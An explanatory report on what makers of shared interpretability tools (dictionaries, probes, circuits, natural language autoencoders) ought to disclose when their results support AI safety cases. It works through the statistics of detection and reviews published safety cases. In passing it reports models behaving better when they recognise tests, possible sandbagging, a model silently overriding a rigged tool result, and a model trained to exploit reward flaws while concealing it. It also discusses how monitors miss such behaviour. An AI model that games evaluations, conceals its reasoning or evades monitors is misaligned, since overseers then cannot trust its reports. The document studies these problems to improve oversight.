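# Reporting standards for shared interpretability tools used in AI safety claims

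## Background: dictionaries, probes, circuits and who relies on them

Interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Building interpretability tools takes a lot of computing power, so laboratories and independent researchers often publish theirs for others to use. Some users then rely partly on the tools' results to argue that a model is safe. Anyone judging such an argument needs to know how well the tool works, and the publisher has much of that information. A reporting standard would require the publisher to report how they evaluated the tool, where it failed, and how many versions they trained before choosing the one they released.

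The shared tools are dictionaries, probes and circuits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes two approaches. Researchers can take a network apart and try to work out what each piece does, which is how they use dictionaries. Or they can start from a human concept, such as deception, and use a probe to look for where the network represents it. Circuit research draws on both approaches, since it starts from a task a person has defined and then looks for the pieces of the network that carry it out.

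### Activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given token. They change with the input, while the model's weights are fixed after training.

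The activations at one token and one layer form a vector $\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{R}^n$, where $n$ is the length of the list. A single number in the vector usually responds to several unrelated kinds of text, so it doesn't stand for one recognisable thing. The leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents far more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in the space and using only a few features at a time.

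### Dictionaries

A dictionary is a learned set of such directions, into which a model's activations can be decomposed. The usual way to get one is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network with an encoder and a decoder. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, define the two halves by a pair of equations, given here in lighter notation:

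$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(E\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{c}), \qquad \mathbf{x}' = D\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{d}.$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are matrices of weights, and $\mathbf{c}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ are lists of constants. The encoder turns the $n$ activations into $\mathbf{z}$, a much longer list of $m$ numbers, and the function $\sigma$ sets many of them to zero. Each of the $m$ positions is a latent, and its number says how strongly that latent is active. Each column of $D$ is the direction that belongs to one latent. The decoder multiplies every direction by its latent's strength and adds up the results, together with $\mathbf{d}$, to get $\mathbf{x}'$, an approximate copy of the original activations. Training adjusts both halves to make this loss small:

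$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |z_j|.$$

The squared distance penalises inaccurate copies. The other term penalises the summed strengths of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents but a less accurate copy. Training for many newer dictionaries penalises the number of active latents directly instead of their summed strength.

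The loss does not refer to concepts, so a latent may or may not match a human one. This is why McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use the word "latents" and keep "feature" for whatever the model itself represents. People or other language models name a latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page gives the example of a feature for words to do with cats, which the phrase "I like cats" activates. A safety researcher would look for something more like "deceiving the user", and a label like that is a hypothesis that somebody still has to test.

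Training does not determine how many latents the dictionary has (its width) or how many should be active at once (its sparsity), so the maker has to choose both. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early paper on the method from 2023, simply set the width as a multiple of $n$. For the smallest of their three models, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, aiming for an average of either 80 or 160 active latents at each width, so the same activations get four different decompositions. In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's large public release, the widths run from about 16,000 to a million. Changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights, can also produce a different dictionary.

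A transcoder is a close relative. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the same activations it received, whereas a transcoder receives what goes into an MLP block and has to predict what comes out. With $\mathbf{y}$ for the block's real output and $\mathbf{y}'$ for the prediction, training makes this sum small:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - y'_i)^2,$$

again with pressure to keep few latents active. Its latents therefore approximate a step of the model's computation, where an autoencoder's latents describe a state. Some transcoders span several layers. In the cross-layer kind, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, the latents at one layer help to predict the outputs of all the later MLP blocks too.

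### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. To build one, the maker collects texts, labels each of them ("deceptive" or "honest", say), runs the model on them and stores the activations. The simplest sort is linear. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe as a baseline, the probe averages over all the tokens in a text. With $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ for the average activations, its score is a weighted sum,

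$$s = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\bar{\mathbf{x}} + b = w_1\bar{x}_1 + w_2\bar{x}_2 + \dots + w_n\bar{x}_n + b,$$

and the probe flags the text if $s$ is above a threshold $t$. Training finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$. The threshold is a separate decision. Kramár and colleagues, who wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, chose theirs on a separate set of examples by minimising a weighted mix of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighing most. Somebody worried about a rarer and worse event might weigh them the other way round. The same team also trained probes from many seeds in order to pick out the ones that fit best, so seeds are part of the search for probes as well.

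A probe takes little extra compute to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. The probe detects a correlation between activations and labels. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a working probe does not show that the model uses the concept.

The standard scores for a probe come from counting. Suppose a deception probe runs on 1,000 transcripts, 50 of which are deceptive. The counts below are invented.

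| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deceptive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the probe flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Lowering the threshold can raise both figures and never lowers either. Either figure is close to useless on its own, since a probe that flags everything has perfect sensitivity. A common fix is to hold one of them constant. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour in AI agents, sets the threshold so that a probe flags 2% of neutral turns, then reports how many deceptive runs it catches.

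AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would average 0.5, and a perfect ranking would get 1.

The table narrows AUROC only to between 0.78 and 0.996. There are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one deceptive and one honest transcript. In 40 × 931 = 37,240 of them, only the deceptive transcript is above the threshold, so the probe certainly ranks the pair correctly. In 10 × 19 = 190, only the honest transcript is above the threshold, so the ranking is certainly wrong. The remaining pairs could be ranked either way. Likewise, a publisher who reports only an AUROC has not said how many cases the probe would miss at the threshold used in practice.

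### Circuits

Researchers looking for a circuit represent the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP blocks, or in some work the latents of a dictionary, and an edge runs from one component to another that reads its output. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The behaviour has to be narrow enough to measure. For example, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use copying in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. After the sequence A B C D, some other text, and then A B C, the model should continue with D.

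Most of the evidence comes from swapping activations, a technique called activation patching. Bayat Makou and colleagues lay it out as three runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and store all the activations.
2. Run it on an altered prompt that lacks the information the behaviour depends on, for instance one in which the earlier sequence never appears.
3. Run it once more, but replace one component's activation with the value from the other run and let everything else proceed as normal.

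A component was necessary if replacing its value on the original prompt with its value from the altered prompt makes the answer wrong. It was sufficient if the reverse replacement restores the correct answer, at least for that pair of prompts.

Testing a whole circuit means keeping the circuit and knocking out the rest, which researchers call ablation. Something has to stand in for the missing activations, though. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) lists the values from a different prompt (resample ablation), an average over many prompts (mean ablation) and constants learned for the purpose (optimal ablation). Plain zeros are another option. The usual score is faithfulness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines, in slightly simplified notation, as

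$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $m$ is the average of some measure of task performance, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything else ablated, and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node ablated. If the full model scores 0.90, the fully ablated one 0.10 and the circuit 0.82, faithfulness is 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.9. The choice of stand-in affects both $m(C)$ and $m(\emptyset)$, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without it.

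### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, such as aerospace and carmaking, also adopted them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies.

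One common layout splits a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. It is easy to leave out, and Feakins and colleagues complain that one published AI framework does so by attaching evidence directly to a claim about cyberattacks.

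With an interpretability tool, the claim might be that a customer-service model does not deceive customers. The evidence might be that a probe for deception flagged none of 20,000 conversations. The argument, which depends on the quality of the probe, would be that if the model did deceive customers, the probe would have flagged at least some of those conversations.

### The maker, the user and the reviewer

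For example, a dictionary's maker might train sixty dictionaries on a model whose weights anyone can download, varying the width, sparsity and seed. They then score them all and upload the four that look best, with a page of documentation.

The user is a company that runs the model as an assistant. It downloads the version of the dictionary that the documentation recommends, finds a few latents labeled as related to deception, and checks whether they activate on its conversation logs. None of them do, and the company writes in its safety case that it found no sign of deception.

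The reviewer might be an auditor, a regulator or a cautious customer. They get the company's document and perhaps a link to the dictionary, which they can download and run again. But the weights of one dictionary don't reveal the other fifty-six, the score used to choose between them, or the concepts for which the maker looked and found no good latent. If the maker didn't write these things down, the reviewer can't find them out, and the user never knew them either.

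The company is made up, but researchers routinely rely on other people's tools. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses transcoders from four outside sources. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the versions of Google's dictionaries marked "canonical" and cites the publisher's own page for the belief that these are reasonably useful. The transcoders had no such default, so the researchers chose one per layer by hand. Someone writing a safety case has little more guidance. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from ready-made safety cases for the models they build on, but that frontier developers do not currently provide them.

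Reviewers' access varies a lot. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six people spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a published Google DeepMind case, with little contact with the company. They could not establish whether "AI model" in the case meant the language model alone or also its tools and guardrails. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had much better access for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It saw the unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and got answers to more than two dozen questions. One claim it had to judge was that an assessment, which drew partly on interpretability, had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. Anthropic both ran that assessment and made the claim. When one organisation is both maker and user, as can easily happen, the reviewer may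 be the only outsider involved.

### Reporting quality and tool quality

Tool quality is how well a tool does its job, and reporting quality is how much an outsider can learn from the documentation about what the maker did and what resulted. A probe that catches 30% of deceptive transcripts is a bad probe, but it is well reported if its maker publishes the full table of counts, the threshold and the number of probes they trained. Users can then see that the probe's failure to flag a transcript is only weak evidence that the transcript is honest. Another probe might catch 95%, but if its maker says only that it performs well, a reviewer has no grounds for calling it excellent, even though it could be. The reporting guidelines that medical journals use address only reporting quality. They list what researchers must state about a study and leave the question of how to run a good one to others.

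METR's review separates the two in a similar way. For each of Anthropic's main claims, METR rates how adequate the information is, how rigorous the analysis is, and how far it agrees with the claim. One claim was that Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR rated the information sufficient, found significant issues in the analysis, and rated its own agreement "uncertain".

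## How a safety argument depends on a tool someone else built

A safety case can use an interpretability tool to support three kinds of claim. A presence claim is that the tool found something in the model, such as a representation of deceiving the user. An absence claim is that the tool found nothing, so there is nothing there. A mechanism claim is that a certain circuit produces a behaviour, which matters for safety mainly when somebody wants to predict the behaviour on new inputs or switch it off. These claims depend on different properties of the tool, so an omission in its documentation can leave one claim unsupported but barely affect another.

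| Claim | Premise about the tool | Undisclosed facts that leave it unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | It responds to the concept its label names | How the maker tested the label, and on which texts |
| Presence | It rarely responds when the concept is missing | False-positive rate; results on a null baseline |
| Presence | The finding is not the best of many attempts | How many latents, probes or layers somebody searched |
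| Absence | It can register the concept at all | Concepts the maker looked for and did not find |
| Absence | It catches most true cases | Sensitivity, the threshold, the number of test cases |
| Absence | The test cases resemble the cases in use | Where the test cases came from; known failures elsewhere |
| Mechanism | Knocking out the rest of the model is a fair test | The stand-in values for the missing activations |
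| Mechanism | No other part of the model can do the same job | Other circuits that scored about as well |
| Mechanism | The circuit does the work on new prompts too | Which prompts served for finding it and which for testing it |

### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

Suppose a reviewer starts with some odds that a transcript is deceptive and then learns whether a probe flagged it. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies those odds by its chance on a deceptive transcript divided by its chance on an honest one. The two multipliers are

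$$\text{flag: } \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{\text{false-positive rate}}, \qquad \text{no flag: } \frac{1-\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

The invented deception probe described earlier had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. A flag from it multiplies the odds of deception by 40, and the absence of a flag cuts them to about a fifth. A much worse probe might have a sensitivity of 30% and the same false-positive rate. Its flags would still multiply the odds by 15, although most of them would be false alarms if deception is rare enough. The absence of a flag would multiply the odds by 0.71, which barely changes them. So a tool that misses most true cases can support a presence claim and be close to useless for an absence claim.

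Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, holds a similar view of the field's tools in general. He is optimistic that they can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

Presence claims are more vulnerable to false positives when the user searches many places. Suppose a user searches a dictionary of 65,000 latents for signs of deception, and each irrelevant latent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking suspicious. The user should expect six or seven suspicious latents even if the model doesn't represent deception. If the safety case describes only the most striking one, a reviewer can't tell it from a real finding.

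An absence claim also assumes that the model behaves the same way under test as in use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with this assumption in Anthropic's alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misalignment dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers steered the model by subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%. The steering removed only part of the awareness, so the true rate could be higher. A deception probe run alongside these behavioural tests would have had the same problem, because it can't detect deception if the model isn't deceiving anyone during the test.

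Mechanism claims depend on identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect shows that the proposed cause is the real one. Averaging can also hide failures on individual prompts. A faithfulness score of 0.9 can mean that a circuit recovers 90% of the performance gap between the fully ablated model and the full model on every prompt. Assuming the prompts are equally hard, it can also mean that the circuit matches the full model on nine prompts out of ten and does no better than the fully ablated model on the tenth. Somebody who wants to switch off a dangerous behaviour by removing the circuit needs to know about that tenth prompt, and whether the rest of the model can produce the behaviour without the circuit. A faithfulness score does not measure the latter.

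### Zero misses in n tests

Suppose a probe flags every one of the $n$ deceptive transcripts its maker tries it on. That doesn't make its miss rate zero. If the real miss rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of getting no misses is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln(1-p) = \frac{\ln 0.05}{n} \approx -\frac{3}{n}.$$

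For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. A probe with a higher miss rate would miss at least one case in $n$ tests more than 95% of the time. With 50 tests the bound is 6%, or 5.8% without the approximation. Getting below 1% takes 299 tests without a miss, and getting to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Multiplying the chances together is only right if the result of one test carries no information about the next. Test sets often don't work like that. Say the 50 transcripts are really five scenarios, each in ten versions with the names and details changed, and the probe always catches either all ten versions or none. Then there were only five tests, and the bound is 45%. A rough correction from survey statistics covers the cases in between. It replaces $n$ with

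$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of versions per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. With $k = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 50 transcripts are worth about nine, and the bound is about 28%. To work any of this out, a reviewer has to know how the maker put the test set together.

The number of probes the maker trained also matters. A probe with a miss rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of passing 50 tests without a miss. If the maker trained ten such probes, and their misses were unrelated, the chance that at least one would pass is 40%. A reviewer who knows about all ten can correct for this by allowing each probe a smaller chance of passing by luck, which raises the upper bound on the miss rate from about 6% to about 10%. Without knowing about the other nine, the reviewer will use the 6% bound and have no way to detect the error.

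The same arithmetic applies to a user's logs. Take the company whose probe flagged none of 20,000 customer conversations. Call the share of deceptive conversations $q$ and the probe's sensitivity $s$, so that each conversation has a chance $qs$ of producing a correct flag. After no flags in $N$ conversations, $qs$ is at most about $3/N$, and therefore

$$q \lesssim \frac{3}{Ns}.$$

At a sensitivity of 80%, the company can say that fewer than about 1 in 5,300 conversations are deceptive. At 30%, the bound is about 1 in 2,000, and at 1%, about 1 in 67. If nobody knows the sensitivity, the company can't set a bound, however many conversations it adds.

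The false-positive rate is also useful here. A probe that flags 2% of honest text should have produced about 400 false alarms in 20,000 conversations. If it produced none, most likely either somebody raised the threshold or these conversations differ from the ones the maker used for testing. In either case, the published sensitivity no longer applies.

### Defeaters and the review of DeepMind's case

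Safety engineers call doubts like these defeaters. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a step of a safety case. One defeater for the company's absence claim is that the maker tested the probe only on English text, while half the company's customers write in Spanish. The complaint that interpretability is immature is too vague to be a defeater, because no particular piece of evidence would resolve it.

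Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby for building and examining safety cases, centres on defeaters. It aims for what they call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. As Barrett and colleagues summarise it, a case needs a positive account of why the claim holds, a negative account of what might be wrong with it, and an assessment of the remaining risk and confidence. They also suggest looking for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. A latent's label could be one. The label "deception", for example, might be true enough for choosing which transcripts to read first but not nearly true enough for deciding to release a model.

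*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is probably the most detailed public attempt to apply the method to an AI company's safety case. Bloomfield was one of the six reviewers, who together spent about four person-months on the review. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The evidence for the second claim was the model's poor performance on tasks meant as proxies for the two abilities.

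The reviewers thought the case was unusually explicit for the field and praised DeepMind for publishing its tests, but they found many gaps. The published case didn't define "severe harm", so they wrote their own definition, which starts at losses above $1 billion or 100 deaths from a single incident. It didn't specify which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees "internal deployment" covered or who would oversee the model's work. They found no hazard analysis, no conditions under which the case would expire, and no statement of whether DeepMind had used it to decide anything. DeepMind had listed several defeaters but had neither estimated the risk they posed nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

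The reviewers asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, the same comparison as in the multipliers above. They decided against publishing numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they concluded in words that the results moderately confirmed the narrow claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the abilities in deployment. The stealth tests were "less independent than the raw count suggests", which is the problem of the five scenarios in ten versions.

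One problem with the safety argument was its premise that severe harm requires expert stealth. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. Nobody involved needed expert stealth, so the premise looks doubtful, and better information about tests or tools would not change that.

### From behavioural tests to interpretability

DeepMind's evidence was about behaviour, and one of the reviewers' objections was that the claim was about abilities inside the model. Interpretability seems like the obvious remedy and might well help, but the reviewers' way of judging the behavioural tests applies almost unchanged to a probe.

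The reviewers asked whether the tasks were a reasonable stand-in for the ability. Someone using a deception probe has to ask whether the transcripts labelled "deceptive" are examples of the kind of deception the safety case is about. A probe trained on models told to lie in a role-play may not react to a model that misleads a customer about a refund. The reviewers also asked how robust the scores were and whether they would carry over to deployment. The probe's user has to answer both of these questions too, mostly from the maker's records.

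Interpretability does help with one of the reviewers' worries, that DeepMind had no proof the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the tests. A probe doesn't rely on the model's cooperation in the same way, because it reads the activations whatever the model writes. But a failed behavioural test usually leaves a transcript that a person can read and argue about. When a probe misses something, the result is a low score, just as it would be if there were nothing to find. The only way to count misses is to run the probe on cases where the answer is known from another source, and the probe's maker is usually the one who has done that.

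Assurance 2.0 already has a place for this kind of information in what it calls a theory, a self-contained description of an assurance method, with the argument for why the method works and the conditions it needs. A safety case can cite the theory, and a reviewer then checks that the conditions hold. DeepMind's case cited no outside theories, so its reviewers skipped this check. A company that relies on a downloaded dictionary could hardly skip it, and the dictionary's maker would have to supply most of the theory.

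### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 is a good example of presence claims in practice. Part of the evidence came from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a newer type of tool that turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Users can read the text directly, whereas a dictionary gives them a list of latents to label.

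An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One of them, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to produce a vector $\mathbf{x}'$ close to the original. Training rewards the pair for making $\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}' \rVert^2$ small. The main score is the fraction of variance explained,

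$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}' \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is here the average activation over the whole set of texts. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable because both models first train on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers asked to imagine what a model reading the passage would be "thinking about". They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also checked whether the two models had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning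 of the words.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. A substantial share of the descriptions' claims about the input text are false, and more training did not reduce that share. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA produced a description that included a chronicle the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's auditors read the descriptions with these patterns in mind. But the patterns come from claims that can be checked against the text, and it is unknown whether they hold for claims about what the model believes or intends.

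### How Anthropic corroborated its readings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the NLA as a source of hypotheses and use other methods to check them. The strongest case involves early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user was a native Russian speaker. The prompt in the example the team examined mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when they changed it to champagne. Across five transcripts, each with a different language, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The team guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They found such examples by searching the training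 data, which didn't depend on any interpretability tool.

A second case was more relevant to safety. The team gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code-running tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. According to the NLA, the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. This was consistent with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each latent in a dictionary contributes to an output. The NLA's text also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. That reading is plausible, but the graph supports only the account of the arithmetic.

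The researchers also tried to change the model's behaviour by editing the NLA's descriptions. In a toy experiment, the instructions offered a reward for even numbers and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random direction. This is evidence that the model represented the reward and that this representation affected its answer. The evidence is fragile, because the researchers report that the original behaviour could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface. Without that disclosure, an outsider who failed to reproduce it would not have known how to interpret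 the failure.

Evaluation awareness was harder to check, because nobody can observe what the model believes. The team sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was in a test. On ordinary coding sessions, 2 out of 50 transcripts met this condition, and the team took this 4% as a rough noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The noise floor is uncertain, because 2 cases in 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The better evidence is that the measure moved in the expected direction when the team steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and mostly fell when they made the prompts more realistic.

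The NLA measure clearly missed cases in one evaluation, which put the model in a position to blackmail an engineer. The model stated its suspicion of a test more often than the measure detected it. Most of the sampled tokens fell outside the part of the response where the model stated this suspicion, and the descriptions at neighbouring tokens did not mention it either. A low NLA score is therefore not enough to conclude that a model doesn't suspect a test.

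An absence claim would also depend on which layer the NLA reads. The team had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers in an earlier study had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system while hiding this. With an NLA trained just before the middle of the model, the agents could find the root cause without seeing any training data. In preliminary tests, NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through, the depth Anthropic used for its main evaluations, mentioned particular biases but not the reward system. A dictionary trained on generic text had a latent for one of those biases, putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. An auditor with only the later-layer NLA or the dictionary could easily have reported finding no sign of a hidden objective.

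Anthropic released training code and NLAs for several open models, but not the Claude NLAs it used for the evaluations above. Chat data made up half the weight in the reinforcement learning for the public NLAs, whereas the Claude NLAs trained on about 95% pretraining-style text. It is reasonable to guess that the public tools have similar strengths and weaknesses, but a user who cites Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 to support a reading from Google's Gemma is relying on that guess.

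Since then, Anthropic has come to rely more on such tools. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team had turned towards shorter-term safety work, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its output may reveal less. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before, also describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. A company whose safety case rested mainly on such a monitor finding nothing would be trusting it more than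 Anthropic does, and probably with less information about when it fails.

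## What current releases and papers disclose

A reviewer checking a claim that relies on someone else's tool has to start with what the tool's maker published. Six kinds of information would help most: how the maker evaluated the tool, how uncertain the scores are, which baselines they used, where the tool failed, how many versions they tried, and what they intend the tool for.

Two large releases and two small ones illustrate current practice. Gemma Scope 2 comes with model cards (short documentation pages) and a technical paper by McDougall and colleagues. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents dictionaries for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. The small releases are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (Kroonen AI, 2026) offers a dictionary for a single layer. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* contains 64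 dictionaries for a model's handling of computer code.

| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Kroonen AI | *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Reconstruction and labels, mostly on one model | Applications only | Training loss | Reconstruction; one application |
| Uncertainty | Extra seeds, no figures | None | None | Reliability of one score |
| Baselines | Alternative designs | Random latents; other training methods | None | Random latents |
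| Failures | Discarded methods | A discarded method; a misread latent | None | Worse on reasoning text |
| Search | Whole grid of sizes | Results by layer | None | Two training stages |
| Intended use | Research, including safety | Model development | Comparing two models | Training a draft model |

### Evaluation

McDougall and colleagues measured how accurately their dictionaries copy activations, and how much worse the language model predicts text when the copy replaces the original. They also had a language model write a label for each latent and then use the label to guess which passages activate it. They note that there is "no consensus" on what makes a reliable metric for dictionaries, so a good score does not prove that a dictionary is reliable.

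The release covers ten models, a base and a chat version at each of five sizes, but the evaluation is much narrower. The text describes the plot of accuracy against sparsity as covering every model, but it shows only the residual stream of the 1-billion-parameter (1B) model. The label scores come from four layers of that model's base version. A comparison of circuits built from different transcoders uses one prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", in the 1B chat version. Only the statistics on how often latents fire cover several model sizes.

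Unless noted otherwise, the evaluation text came from the same distribution as the training text. The team made each chat dictionary by fine-tuning the base one on chat responses, and cites earlier work suggesting that dictionaries transfer well between base and chat models. But neither the main text nor the two appendices, which cover firing frequencies and code for faster training, give a reconstruction score for conversations. For a safety claim about an assistant, this is probably the biggest gap. The paper also includes no test on texts in which a concept is known to be present, so a user can't get a sensitivity or a false-positive rate for any latent.

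More coverage is feasible. For the first Gemma Scope, in 2024, Google DeepMind evaluated every dictionary on standard metrics and released the results.

The model card that McDougall and colleagues wrote for the 4B chat model has no scores. It recommends dictionaries with 64,000 or 256,000 latents and medium sparsity, but its sample code loads one with 16,000 latents, few of them active. The code also specifies layer 12, while the paper's table lists layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for that part of the release. The card also describes the same dictionaries as trained on the 270M base model, probably because somebody copied the text from another card. The mistake is easy to make and to fix, but a reviewer needs to know which model a dictionary belongs to.

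Deng and colleagues report neither reconstruction nor label scores for Qwen-Scope. They evaluate it through applications, such as a toxicity classifier. For each layer, they found the latents that fire more often on toxic texts than on clean ones, then flagged any new text in which one of those latents fired. On 1,000 held-out English texts, half of them toxic, the classifier reached an F1 score above 0.90 at its best layer.

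F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. When half the texts are toxic, it works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s+f},$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate. An F1 of 0.90 fits a classifier that catches 82% of toxic texts and raises no false alarms. It also fits one that catches all of them and flags 22% of clean texts. Those are very different tools for a safety case, and the report doesn't give the two rates separately.

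The classifier will also raise more false alarms on longer texts, because a single firing anywhere is enough to flag the whole text. If a clean comment has a 10% chance of setting it off, a clean conversation of 25 such comments has a 93% chance, assuming the firings are independent. So the published score wouldn't apply to whole conversations.

Most of the Qwen-Scope dictionaries were trained on base models, while most users will care about models that have been trained further. Qwen states on its model card that using the dictionaries on those models is "reasonable" in most situations. That may well be right, but the card includes no evidence for it.

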